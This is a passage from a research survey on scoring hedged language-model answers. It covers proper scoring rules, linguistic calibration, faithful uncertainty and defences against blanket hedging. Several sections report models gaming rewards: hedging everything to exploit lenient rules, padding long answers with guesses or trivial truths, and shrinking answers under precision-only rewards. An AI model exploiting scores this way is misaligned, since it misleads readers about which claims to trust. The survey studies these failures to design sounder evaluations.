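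Proper scoring rules build in a choice of L, even though they seem to avoid it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a user who sets a threshold t and sees an answer only if the model's stated confidence reaches t. In their bounded version of the penalty score, a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1. If all thresholds from 0 to 100% are equally likely, the average reward is exactly the one that Damani and colleagues use. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 100% produces a logarithmic rule. Choosing the Brier score therefore assumes that users are as likely to want 10% certainty as 90%, but few patients would accept 10%.

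Wu and colleagues also tried a more direct approach, telling the model a different threshold for each question during training. The model barely responded to the threshold and refused too often even when it was zero. Training the model to state its confidence worked better. On difficult math problems, abstaining improved the resulting 4-billion-parameter model's ratio of right to wrong answers much more than it improved GPT-5's. On SimpleQA, which the model was not trained on, its calibration was about as good as that of Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though its accuracy was far lower. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) returns to the direct approach with a new training method, on the grounds that a fixed penalty commits a model to one level of risk tolerance.

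A designer who worries more about overconfidence than underconfidence can also choose a proper rule that penalizes overconfidence more heavily. Tan and colleagues tested one that gives q points for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer at 90% confidence then loses 1.40 points, compared with 0.81 under the Brier score. Rules of this kind generally made models less overconfident. This one also reduced accuracy on the easy problems in one math dataset from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it gives models no reason to answer wrongly.

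### Whether partial credit excuses falsehoods

A supporter of strict grading can object, with some justification, that all these rules reward models for making more false claims. In the example with L = 1, a model that is 40% sure should hedge rather than abstain. Over ten such questions, it makes six false claims and four true ones and scores 0.5 points more than if it had abstained, but readers who forget the hedges are worse off.

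The objection is strongest against rules that do not penalize a hedged falsehood or even give it credit. Certainty-based marking has this problem at its lowest certainty level, and so does the answer-level score in *Trust Before Fusion*, which gives an "uncertain" answer 0.25 whether or not its content is right. Any guess labeled "uncertain" earns the same credit, so the score does not reward a model for offering its best one.

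It is weaker against a table in which b is above zero, because a hedged falsehood then scores less than abstaining. The scorer can also decide how many falsehoods to tolerate. Setting b equal to a puts the lower edge of the band at 50%, so hedging a claim more likely to be false than true scores worse on average than abstaining. The band then exists only if L is above 1. With L = 3 and both a and b at 0.5, a model should abstain below 50%, hedge between 50% and 83%, and answer flatly above that. Testers can publish the number of false claims, hedged and flat, beside the score, so that anyone who expects the hedges to get lost can apply the strict rule.

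## Linguistic calibration and faithful uncertainty

Partial-credit rules reward models for hedging the right claims, but hedges can be judged by two standards. Linguistic calibration requires hedges to match how often claims are true, so about 60% of the claims a model marks "about 60% sure" should be correct. Faithful uncertainty requires hedges to match the model's own confidence, so "about 60% sure" should mean that the model would give the same answer in about 60% of repeated attempts. A model that gives the same false answer every time and states it without a hedge is faithful, but its confidence misleads the reader.

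### Matching hedges to the truth

Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, applied calibration to the wording of a chatbot's replies. They gave trivia questions to BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for casual conversation, and had people label whether each reply was correct and how confident it sounded. About 29% of the replies sounded confident, but only 14% of those were right.

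Mielke and colleagues then added a calibrator, a small network that uses the chatbot's internal activations to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. They also retrained the chatbot to reword a reply as confident or unsure while keeping the same answer. The combined system uses the confident wording when the estimate is above 37.5% and the unsure wording otherwise. When asked what kind of animal a garron is (a pony), the original chatbot called it a type of lizard. The combined system wrote, "I'm not sure, but I think it's a type of lizard."

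The share of confident replies that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%, while overall accuracy stayed at about 5%. But the number of confident replies fell from 1,062 to 72 out of 3,793, so the number of confident replies that were right fell from about 145 to 28. The system now hedged most of the answers it got right. Most of its confident replies were still wrong, which is far from what a reader expects of an unhedged statement.

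The calibrator did almost as well when it was given only the question and not BlenderBot's answer. Some kinds of question, such as those beginning with "who", were harder for BlenderBot. A system can therefore improve its hedging by learning which questions are hard, without detecting uncertainty about a particular answer.

### Scoring a passage through its reader

BlenderBot's replies mostly made one claim each, whereas a long answer can make dozens with different degrees of confidence. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, therefore define linguistic calibration by what a reader can predict after reading the whole passage:

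1. A model writes a passage, z, in reply to an open request such as "Write a paragraph about...".
2. The reader later faces a specific question, x, on the same topic.
3. The reader uses the passage to assign a probability to each possible answer. This forecast is f(x, z).
4. The passage's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the right answer.

A model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated. Band and colleagues justify this definition by how people use forecasts to make decisions. If a doctor's forecasts of a patient's condition are calibrated, the doctor can correctly estimate the average harm from each way of choosing treatments, and so choose the best one.

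One of their test passages is about a classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel. The passage gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance, *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* 5% and some other book 5%. The correct answer is *Treasure Island*, so a reader who adopts these figures scores ln 0.75, or about −0.29. If the answer had been *Tom Sawyer*, the score would have been ln 0.05, or about −3.0. If the passage had named only *Treasure Island* and the reader had believed it completely, the score would have been 0 in the first case and minus infinity in the second.

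This method avoids most of the decisions that make hedged claims hard to score. The scorer doesn't have to extract claims or decide whether a false one still counts as an error after "I think", or whether three candidate answers are one claim or three. The passage's claims and hedges affect the score only through the probability that the reader gives to the right answer. The scorer needs a reference answer to the question, but no labels for sentences in the passage.

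The drawback is that a claim affects the score only if it bears on one of the questions asked. A biography from the same study gives the birthplace of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne as either Ireland or Scotland, but he was born in South Africa. A reader who splits the probability between the two countries gets the worst possible score on a question about Byrne's birthplace, but the mistake doesn't affect the score if all the questions are about cars. A test of this kind therefore needs questions that cover most of the passages' content.

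### Training with a simulated reader

Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two stages. They had another language model rewrite each question from the trivia dataset TriviaQA as a request for a paragraph.

The first stage teaches the model to state its confidence. Before this training, the model writes many paragraphs for the same request. A stronger model then merges them into one and gives each claim a confidence level based on how many of the paragraphs contain it. If nine out of ten paragraphs name *Treasure Island*, the merged paragraph gives that answer a probability of about 90%. Band and colleagues then fine-tune the model on these merged paragraphs.

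The second stage uses reinforcement learning with the logarithmic score as the reward. Human readers would be far too slow, so two small models replace them. One lists the possible answers to the question found in a passage, and the other gives each a probability. Because the second model rates each answer separately, the reward includes a penalty if the probabilities do not add up to 100%.

The table compares the result with a version of Llama 2 7B that Band and colleagues trained only to include right answers. Each cell gives accuracy, then calibration error.

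| Test | Trained for right answers only | Calibration training, first stage | Calibration training, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, simulated reader | 63.3% / 0.37 | 61.0% / 0.17 | 64.7% / 0.11 |
| TriviaQA, human readers | 59.6% / 0.40 | 57.4% / 0.16 | 60.1% / 0.12 |
| Science exam questions | 56.1% / 0.44 | 54.9% / 0.31 | 56.9% / 0.21 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0% / 0.62 | 38.5% / 0.39 | 38.9% / 0.34 |
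| Biographies, claim by claim | 39.9% / 0.60 | 44.5% / 0.30 | 46.8% / 0.27 |

Calibration improved greatly with no loss of accuracy, and human readers benefited about as much as simulated ones. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 without special instructions was more accurate (78%) than the trained Llama model, but its calibration error (0.22) was twice as high. The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar subjects. On biomedical questions, the error was still 0.34, which leaves readers badly overconfident. Band and colleagues attribute some of the higher accuracy on biographies to vaguer claims, which are easier to get right.

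The human readers were told to ignore what they already knew about the answer, and many of the confidence statements were percentages. The experiment therefore shows that people can use stated probabilities, but it gives much less evidence of how they would use hedges such as "possibly".

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that keeps the confidence labels out of the answer. It trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then to drop or soften whatever depends on the unreliable steps. The labels in the training data come from VeriScore, so they are again based on factual accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, the average VeriScore on five long-answer tests rose from 65.6 to 70.6, whereas a method based on abstaining lowered it to 30.2. VeriScore gives no credit for hedging itself, so the gain does not show whether the softened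 claims convey the right amount of doubt.

### Measuring faithful uncertainty

In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed a measure that does not depend on whether claims are true. It compares two numbers between 0 and 1 for each claim in a reply. Intrinsic confidence is the model's consistency when the tester repeats the question, usually 20 times:

confidence = 1 − (share of new answers that contradict the claim).

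The other number is decisiveness, the confidence that the wording alone would give a reader. The faithfulness of the reply is

1 − (average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims).

Suppose a model writes, "*To Serve and Protect* is a Canadian reality series. I think it debuted on KING-TV." None of 20 new answers contradicts the first sentence, but eight name a different station, so the model's confidence is 1.0 in the first claim and 0.6 in the second. If the judge rates their decisiveness at 1.0 and 0.65, the gaps are 0 and 0.05, and faithfulness is 1 minus their mean, or 0.975. Without "I think", the second gap would be 0.4 and faithfulness would fall to 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the model hedged so heavily that readers gave KING-TV only a 20% chance, because the measure penalizes too much and too little doubt equally. The score does not depend on whether the claims are correct,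 and the series actually debuted on KVOS-TV.

A model that is highly confident in nearly every answer could get a high average faithfulness score without ever hedging. To compare models fairly, Yona and colleagues sort replies into ten confidence bands and give each band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, because its decisiveness is always 1 and its faithfulness therefore equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 across the bands.

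A model whose wording is independent of its confidence can score above 0.5, the score that Yona and colleagues' 2026 paper gives for such a model. If every claim had a decisiveness of 0.5, for example, the gap between decisiveness and confidence would average 0.25 and the score would be 0.75. A score of 0.6 or 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges reflect its confidence, unless the tester also confirms that decisiveness rises with confidence.

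### Progress since 2024

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions, with poor results. Without special instructions, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when unsure raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. Even then, the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without hedging.

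*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets and found much the same results. It also improved the judge. On 300 hedged answers, the new judge's decisiveness ratings had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, compared with 0.21 for the 2024 set-up. The exact scores from 2024 are therefore less reliable than the general pattern, which also appeared with the better judge.

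The same study found that methods for making confidence match the truth could make wording less faithful. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini scored 0.57 with a simple request to hedge, but only 0.21 when Liu and colleagues added a method that has the model list facts and reflect on them before answering. The 0.21 is hard to interpret because even the worst possible wording scores about 0.25 when a model's confidence covers all ten bands. A lower score suggests that some bands were empty, and then scores can't be compared fairly between models.

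Their own remedy was metacognitive prompting, in which one language model writes instructions telling another to reflect on how sure it is and express that in its answer. This improved faithfulness by up to 61% and required no training. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, instead fine-tuned models on their own sampled answers, after adding hedges that reflected how much the samples varied. They aimed to change how the model words its answers without changing which answers it gives.

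The best results so far come from Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. Their model puts a confidence figure after each sentence and earns a reward when the figure matches the model's consistency across samples. Smaller rewards for correct answers and factual calibration keep it from becoming more faithful but less accurate. The model also predicts how faithful its own figures are. When a reply is more faithful than average, training reinforces it more strongly if that prediction was accurate. Another language model then replaces the figures with hedges in ordinary words.

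The table shows averages over ten datasets. The faithfulness score is a refined version of the 2024 measure and depends less on how a model's confidence is distributed.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added method | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| Metacognitive prompting | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
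| Fine-tuning on hedged samples | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With self-prediction added | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, reworded as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Two much larger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.61 and 0.70 with metacognitive prompts. The new method also worked about equally well at every level of confidence, which a model that hedged every claim the same way could not do. The other methods mostly failed on low-confidence claims, which most need a hedge.

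Separating the confidence figure from the wording also keeps the meaning of hedges consistent. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* found that a model's "perhaps" reflects different levels of confidence on different datasets. A fixed table that converts figures into hedges avoids this, and developers can change the style of the hedges without retraining the model. Yeh and colleagues, whose system also adds hedges afterwards, note that its calibration can be no better than the confidence estimate it starts from. Their most robust estimate required several samples per question, which takes more compute.

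Models that write out long chains of reasoning are harder to assess because their confidence can change along the way. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adapts the measure to seven such models. It found that distillation, or training one model on another's output, changes a model's internal confidence but not necessarily how decisively it writes. A distilled model's wording can therefore stop matching its confidence.

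### The feasibility argument

Yona and colleagues argued in 2026 that models can achieve faithful uncertainty but may not be able to answer without errors. They based the second claim on a simulation in which a well-calibrated model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its errors from 25% to 5%. The simulated model's AUROC was 0.71, near the bottom of the usual range of 0.70 to 0.85.

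This model gets 750 of every 1,000 questions right and 250 wrong. Reducing the wrong answers to 50 (5% of all questions) leaves only about 360 right ones, so about 12% of the remaining answers are wrong. The loss of right answers falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more. No method identified in the paper had reached that level on questions that depend on knowledge.

The argument for faithful uncertainty is that it requires no comparison with the outside world. A model's confidence depends on its parameters, and its wording is its output. Developers can measure both, so they can train the model to match its wording to its confidence, even on questions whose answers nobody knows. The model has to detect that its confidence in an answer is 60%, but not whether that answer is correct.

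The results from 2026 support the claim that training can bring wording and confidence much closer together. The other half of the argument is less certain, because better methods might yet find a signal inside the model that separates truth from error. Yona and colleagues doubt that a single signal could cover the huge number of obscure facts. They cite an experiment in which models learned to confess to deliberate rule-breaking but not to hallucinations, presumably because nothing inside the models marked the hallucinations as false.

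They also acknowledge practical problems. Training examples go out of date as a model learns. If it now knows a fact, an example that teaches it to say "I'm not sure" about that fact would make it unfaithful. A model might also learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something obscure, regardless of its own uncertainty. The BlenderBot calibrator shows how well such a shortcut can work.

The most important limit is that faithful hedges are only as informative as the model's confidence. If only 30% of the answers at 60% confidence are right, a faithful "about 60% sure" will mislead the reader. With an AUROC of 0.71, many right and wrong answers would also get the same wording, and the reader would have to check which were right.

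### Where the standards disagree

If a model's consistency matches its accuracy, the same hedge satisfies both standards. The two often roughly match, which is why the first stage of Band and colleagues' training improved calibration so much using only how often the model repeated each claim. The table shows what happens when consistency and accuracy differ, assuming that readers take a flat answer as certain and "about 60% sure" literally.

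| Model repeats its answer | Such answers are right | Wording | Faithfulness | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of the time | 60% of the time | Flat | 0.95 | 40 points too confident |
| 95% of the time | 60% of the time | "About 60% sure" | 0.65 | Calibrated |
| 60% of the time | 90% of the time | Flat | 0.60 | 10 points too confident |
| 60% of the time | 90% of the time | "About 60% sure" | 1.00 | 30 points too doubtful |

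Training can improve a model on one standard while making it worse on the other. In the 2026 experiments with Llama, adding self-prediction raised faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.84 but worsened the Brier score, which compares the model's consistency with its accuracy, from 0.20 to 0.26. With Qwen, both measures improved.

It is debatable whether the calibrated wording in the second row is dishonest. Someone who always remembers the same station, but knows that their memory for stations is poor, would be right to say "I think". Resampling measures how consistently a model gives an answer, which may not match the model's best estimate of whether the answer is right. If a model can make such an estimate, the estimate better represents its belief, and the hedge would be honest. The standards would then differ only when the estimate was wrong.

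### What each score should measure

A factuality score should use linguistic calibration because its readers want to know how far they can rely on a claim. A model's consistency matters to them only as evidence of that. A model that states a dangerous drug dose without hedging gets a full score for faithfulness if it is certain of the dose. A factuality score therefore needs reference answers and has to penalize errors even when the model expresses its confidence faithfully.

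An honesty score should use faithful uncertainty, because it measures whether the model conveyed the doubt it had. The score should penalize a correct answer stated with more confidence than the model had, but not a sincere mistake. If the model flatly answers KVOS-TV but 14 of 20 new answers contradict it, the answer has a faithfulness of only 0.3 even though it is correct. The score also works on questions without known answers, although it requires about 20 extra replies per question and a judge that interprets hedges as people do.

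Faithfulness is a risky target by itself because a model can improve its score by answering more consistently, without expressing its uncertainty any better. If a developer removes all randomness from sampling, every repeated answer is the same, measured confidence is 100%, and unhedged wording counts as perfectly faithful. Training that narrows the range of a model's answers has a similar effect. Testers therefore need to fix the sampling settings and publish accuracy alongside faithfulness.

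Having both scores also helps developers decide what to fix. A model that is faithful but poorly calibrated needs more knowledge or a better estimate of its own reliability, and better wording will not help. If a model is unfaithful but its internal confidence matches its accuracy, it only has to learn to express that confidence.

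## Blanket hedging and how to prevent it

Blanket hedging means hedging all or most claims alike, regardless of the model's confidence in each. It is an easy way to exploit a lenient scoring rule because it doesn't require identifying which answers are weak. It also makes hedges useless to readers, since an "I think" before every sentence doesn't help them decide which sentences to check.

Some model-written text already resembles blanket hedging. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 argumentative essays by four language models with 150 by human writers. "Performed hesitancy", or wording that sounds uncertain without citing evidence or limiting the claim, was twice as dense in the models' essays. The prompts may explain part of the difference, because only the models were instructed to engage honestly with uncertainty.

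Hedging more often does not make the hedges informative. Yeh and colleagues compared their lexicon-based system with a baseline in which models simply gave hedged answers, and the baseline's gains were small and inconsistent. With Mistral 7B on one dataset, the baseline raised calibration error from 0.239 to 0.251, while the full system lowered it to between 0.109 and 0.120.

### Hedging everything under each rule

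Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is right on 45 of the 50 answers it is more confident about and on 15 of the other 50. It can state every answer flatly, hedge every answer, or hedge only the 50 it is less confident about. If a scoring rule needs a numerical confidence, a flat answer counts as 100% and a blanket hedge as 60%. With selective hedging, the more confident answers count as 90% and the less confident ones as 30%.

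| Rule | All flat | All hedged | Weaker half hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict grading with L = 1, points | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Only false hedged answers count as abstentions, attempted accuracy | 60% | 100% | 92% |
| Hedged claims discarded, precision | 60% | No claims left | 90% |
| Partial credit (L = 1, a = 0.5, b = 0.25), points | 20 | 20 | 38.75 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
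| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Average logarithmic score (lower is better) | Infinite | 0.67 | 0.47 |

Strict grading prevents models from gaining by blanket hedging, but it doesn't reward selective hedging either. The second rule is the easiest to exploit, because a model that hedges every answer gets perfect attempted accuracy even with 40 false answers. The same happens in a long-answer test if the extractor keeps "possibly" and the verifier accepts any claim that contains it.

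Discarding hedged claims makes it pointless to hedge every claim, because nothing remains to score. But a model can still get a precision of 100% by hedging everything except one certain claim, which makes this the best strategy for precision. VeriScore's recall term largely prevents this, since one supported claim against a target of ten gives an F1 of only 18%.

Under the partial-credit table, hedging every answer and hedging none score the same because the model's average accuracy is exactly 60%, the point at which flat and hedged answers have equal expected scores. Selective hedging almost doubles the score. But a model that is right half the time, and can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, would still score highest by hedging everything. It would get 12.5 points, compared with zero for answering flatly or abstaining. This is reasonable because such a model can't give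 the reader a more informative answer.

### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration error cannot distinguish the last two strategies in the table, because both are perfectly calibrated. A developer who trained a model on calibration error alone could get a perfect score by measuring the model's average accuracy and having it state that figure as its confidence in every claim.

The Brier score does distinguish them, and a formula that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains how. It groups claims by stated confidence and splits the average score into three parts:

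Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Suppose a group contains a share w of all claims, has a stated confidence of q, and is right with frequency r. The model's overall accuracy is m. Then, adding over the groups,

- reliability = Σ w(q − r)²
- resolution = Σ w(r − m)²
- uncertainty = m(1 − m)

Reliability is a squared version of calibration error, so zero is best. Resolution measures how much the groups' accuracy differs from the average, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, so hedging does not change it.

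| Strategy | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flat | 0.16 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| "60%" on everything | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| "90%" on half, "30%" on half | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The selective model's Brier score is 0.09 better than the blanket hedger's, all of it from resolution. Blanket hedging improves on flat answers by 0.16, almost two thirds of the selective model's total improvement. A better Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned which claims to hedge. Testers should compare the model's score with m(1 − m), the score of a model that always states its average accuracy, m.

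Damani and colleagues' training reward improved the Brier score on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.21. The trained model was right 62.1% of the time, and attaching "62.1% sure" to every answer would have scored about 0.235, so blanket hedging could have produced roughly five sixths of the improvement. The model also learned to discriminate between correct and incorrect answers, with an AUROC of 0.69. One of their comparison methods, a simple probe of an ordinary model's internal state, was much closer to a blanket hedger. Its calibration error was only 0.10, but its AUROC was 0.55 and its Brier score was 0.24, slightly worse than a constant forecast.

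Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, applied Murphy's formula to small Qwen models. They compared confidence stated in words, a probe of the model's internal state, and agreement among ten sampled answers. On 842 questions, of which the models answered about 28% correctly, the results were:

| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
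|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in words | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Ranking these methods by calibration error would put them in exactly the wrong order. Verbal confidence had the lowest calibration error because, after adjustment, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. But it had half the resolution of sample agreement and the worst Brier score. It was still somewhat informative, since its Brier score was better than the roughly 0.202 a constant forecast would have received.

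### Padding a long answer

Under a proper scoring rule, a model does best by stating its true confidence in each claim it makes. The rule doesn't control which claims the model chooses to make in a long answer, unlike in a short-answer test, where the evaluator chooses the question.

Suppose a scorer applies Damani and colleagues' reward, which they designed for single answers, to every claim in a biography and adds up the results. A false claim at 10% confidence loses 0.01 points and a true one gains 0.19. If one in ten such claims is true, each adds 0.01 points on average. Ten claims at 90% confidence would earn about 8.1 points. Adding 200 guesses at 10% would raise the total to about 10.1, although around 180 of them would be false.

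Averaging over claims removes the reward for bad guesses but adds one for stating trivial truths. Ten claims at 60% confidence, six of them true, have an average Brier score of 0.24. Adding ten statements like "Canada is a country" at 100% confidence improves the average to 0.12. Padding can also inflate plain precision. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times, and proposes counting only claims that are informative and don't repeat other claims.

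A fixed penalty per claim can also discourage low-confidence padding. With the 0.09-point penalty from the earlier example, each 10% guess loses 0.08 points on average, so the 200 guesses would lose 16 points in total. But the penalty also discourages the model from offering a 25% guess that a reader might have wanted to check, and it doesn't deter padding with trivial truths.

A more complete remedy is to choose the questions in advance. For an article about *To Serve and Protect*, the questions might cover the station, the year of the debut and eight other facts. Each answer found in the article earns the reward for its stated confidence, and each missing answer earns zero. Trivial truths and repetitions then add nothing to the score. Low-confidence guesses can raise it only if they answer one of the ten questions, all of which cover things the evaluator wanted to know.

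False claims about other subjects go unscored, as they do with scores based on readers' forecasts, so testers also need to count errors in the rest of the text. They should keep the exact questions hidden, because a developer who knows them can train a model to cover those ten facts and neglect the rest.

### What models learned from factuality rewards

Several groups have trained models on rewards for factual accuracy and found that the models learned to earn the reward without serving its purpose. These experiments did not score hedges separately, but they show how models respond when a reward penalizes false claims and does not account for usefulness.

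In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), rewarding a model only for precision raised its precision by 24.7 percentage points. Its answers also contained more supported facts, but they won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's answers, apparently because some facts were less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the gain in precision. When the reward instead put much more weight on detail, the model made 88% more factual claims than the original and its win rate was 45.7%.

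*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) tested the same work's reward along with four other methods. The reward gave higher scores to biographies with more "filler", meaning true claims that do not address the prompt. About 36% of the retrained model's biographies contained filler. However, the other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher rates, up to about 46%, and the retraining run used only a tenth of the original training. The reward fails to discourage filler, but the experiment does not show that it caused any.

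Another of the five methods, FAITH, rewards short answers that match a reference. The resulting model wrote biographies with an average of 0.4 supported claims. It had the highest precision of all the methods and the lowest F1.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared rewards more directly in *From Refuse to Richness*. One reward depended only on whether every sentence in an answer had support, and another on how much of a question-specific checklist the answer covered. A third combined support, coverage and a small bonus for relevance. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B.

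| Training reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |
| Support, coverage and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, partly by making the answers shorter and less complete. The effect was stronger in a Llama model, whose answers shrank from 19.4 factual sentences to 8.6. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, captions also became much shorter when a judge gave each one a single overall score, and they contained fewer false details but omitted more.

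A coverage requirement penalizes models for saying too little and gives no credit for filler, but it also pushes them to write about things they don't know. When coverage was the only reward, the share of fully supported answers fell by more than half. The combined reward improved both coverage and support over the untrained model, but the gain in support was less than half of what the support-only reward achieved.

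Checklists also take work to produce. Wang and colleagues had two language models each draft a checklist for every question and a third merge the drafts, so answers got no coverage credit for anything both drafts missed.

A checklist by itself does not prevent blanket hedging, because the judge still has to decide whether "possibly KVOS-TV" covers the point about the station. If the judge gives full credit for true hedged claims and no penalty for false ones, a model can cover the whole list with hedged guesses. Scoring each point with the partial-credit table would avoid this.

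### Limits on the number of hedges

*ClaimDiff-RL* has the most explicit defence against excessive hedging. It trains an image captioner with a judge that compares each caption with a reference caption and checks the differences against the image. The judge is instructed to count "possibly A", "might be A" and "A or B" as errors when the image clearly shows what is there, but to accept them when the image is ambiguous.

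A second step simply counts hedges. The caption gets one free hedge for every 90 words, and the remaining hedges reduce its reward:

new reward = reward × exp(−0.1 × number of excess hedges).

Each excess hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905. A 200-word caption can have two hedges without penalty, so one with seven has five in excess and keeps about 61% of its reward. The program counts expressions from a fixed list, which includes "probably", "appears", "around" and "hard to tell", as well as many uses of "or".

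The trained model used 0.89 hedging expressions per 100 words with this penalty and 1.75 without it. Both versions kept the judge's rule about ambiguous wording, so the comparison tests only the effect of the counting step.

Fewer hedges did not clearly make the captions more accurate. Captions averaged 1.60 false details and 0.76 missing details before the penalty was added, and 1.52 and 0.80 afterward. On a larger set of images, the number of errors relative to the reference captions rose from 0.52 to 0.68. These differences are small, and the study doesn't report how many of the lost hedges had been justified.

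The hedge count is the more troubling part of the design because it doesn't take the image into account. Five justified hedges about a blurred photograph receive the same penalty as five evasive ones about a clear photograph. Suppose a caption has already used all the hedges it is allowed without penalty, and the judge finds ten differences from the reference. In the version of the reward that counts only the caption's own errors, one more hedge lowers the score by 0.095 points, even if the judge considers it justified. A major error lowers it by 0.1 points and a missing detail by about 0.08. The model therefore scores higher by omitting a detail than by hedging it. It also scores higher on average by stating a guess without a hedge, unless the guess is more than 95% likely to be wrong.

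Those figures depend on the number of differences. If the judge finds only five, each error deducts 0.2 points, and hedging scores better than an unhedged guess once the guess is more than about 48% likely to be wrong. In either case, the problem with a quota is that the right number of hedges depends on how much the model knows. An article about an obscure television series may need a dozen hedges, while one about a famous film may need none.

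The judge's rule is better because it depends on whether the doubt was justified. It suits captioning, where the model can see the same image as the judge, and it would also suit questions about a supplied document. It would not work for questions a model answers from memory. SimpleQA's questions all have clear answers, so the rule would count every hedge as unjustified, even though the model cannot look the answers up.

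Models can also find hedges that are not on the list, as *ClaimDiff-RL* acknowledges. A model might write "my best guess is a pony" and avoid the penalty. A longer list would catch more of these hedges, but it would also catch more cases where the same words are not used to hedge.

### Lower credit and measures of discrimination

Any partial-credit rule must give hedged truths less credit than flat ones, and this is a gentler defence against blanket hedging than a quota. A hedge's effect on the expected score then depends on how likely the claim is to be true. In the 100-question example, hedging the stronger half would lose 22.5 points on the 45 right answers and save 3.75 on the five wrong ones. Hedging the weaker half would lose 7.5 points on right answers and save 26.25 on wrong ones.

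A model loses some credit when it justifiably hedges an answer that turns out to be right, but justified hedges still raise its score on average. The bigger risk is that a grader or reward model that already marks hedges down will cancel this gain.

Testers can also measure discrimination directly. A blanket hedger has a resolution of zero and an AUROC of 0.5, however well its average confidence matches its accuracy. But AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels. A model that gave 99% to every true claim and 98% to every false one would have a perfect AUROC, yet a reader who took the numbers literally would believe the false claims almost as strongly as the true ones. Damani and colleagues found a less extreme case, in which the average probability that a model assigned to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72 but a calibration error of 0.36.

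Discrimination scores also depend on how the tester asks for confidence. Ghosh and colleagues used three formats: a percentage, a choice of five labels, and a choice to answer or pass with stated penalties. Rank correlations between the formats were only −0.07 to 0.25. The models gave a confidence of at least 90% in 87% of cases, but passed on more than a quarter of those questions when a wrong answer carried a two-point penalty. A model can thus look uniformly confident in one format and show some sensitivity to its limits in another.

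The faithfulness score is a weaker safeguard against blanket hedging because a model that hedges every claim at medium strength can score 0.75. That is well above the 0.5 that Eikema and colleagues give for wording unrelated to confidence.

Yona and colleagues recommend publishing a whole utility-error curve instead of a single measure of calibration or discrimination. To draw one, the tester withholds the model's least confident answers a few at a time and plots how many right answers remain at each error rate. The two calibrated strategies from the 100-question example have very different curves. The selective model can get down to five errors by withholding the less confident half of its answers, and it keeps 45 of its 60 right answers. The blanket hedger has no basis for choosing which answers to withhold, so it must pick at random and keeps only about 7.5 right answers at the same number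 of errors.

The curve can also show when an apparent improvement comes only from answering less. In the tests by Amatya and colleagues, a method called FLAME raised attempted accuracy on SimpleQA from 18.1% to 21.5%, but the share of questions the model declined also rose, from 81.2% to 85.1%, and its overall accuracy fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. Yona and colleagues would count such a change as progress only if the model gave more right answers at the same error rate.

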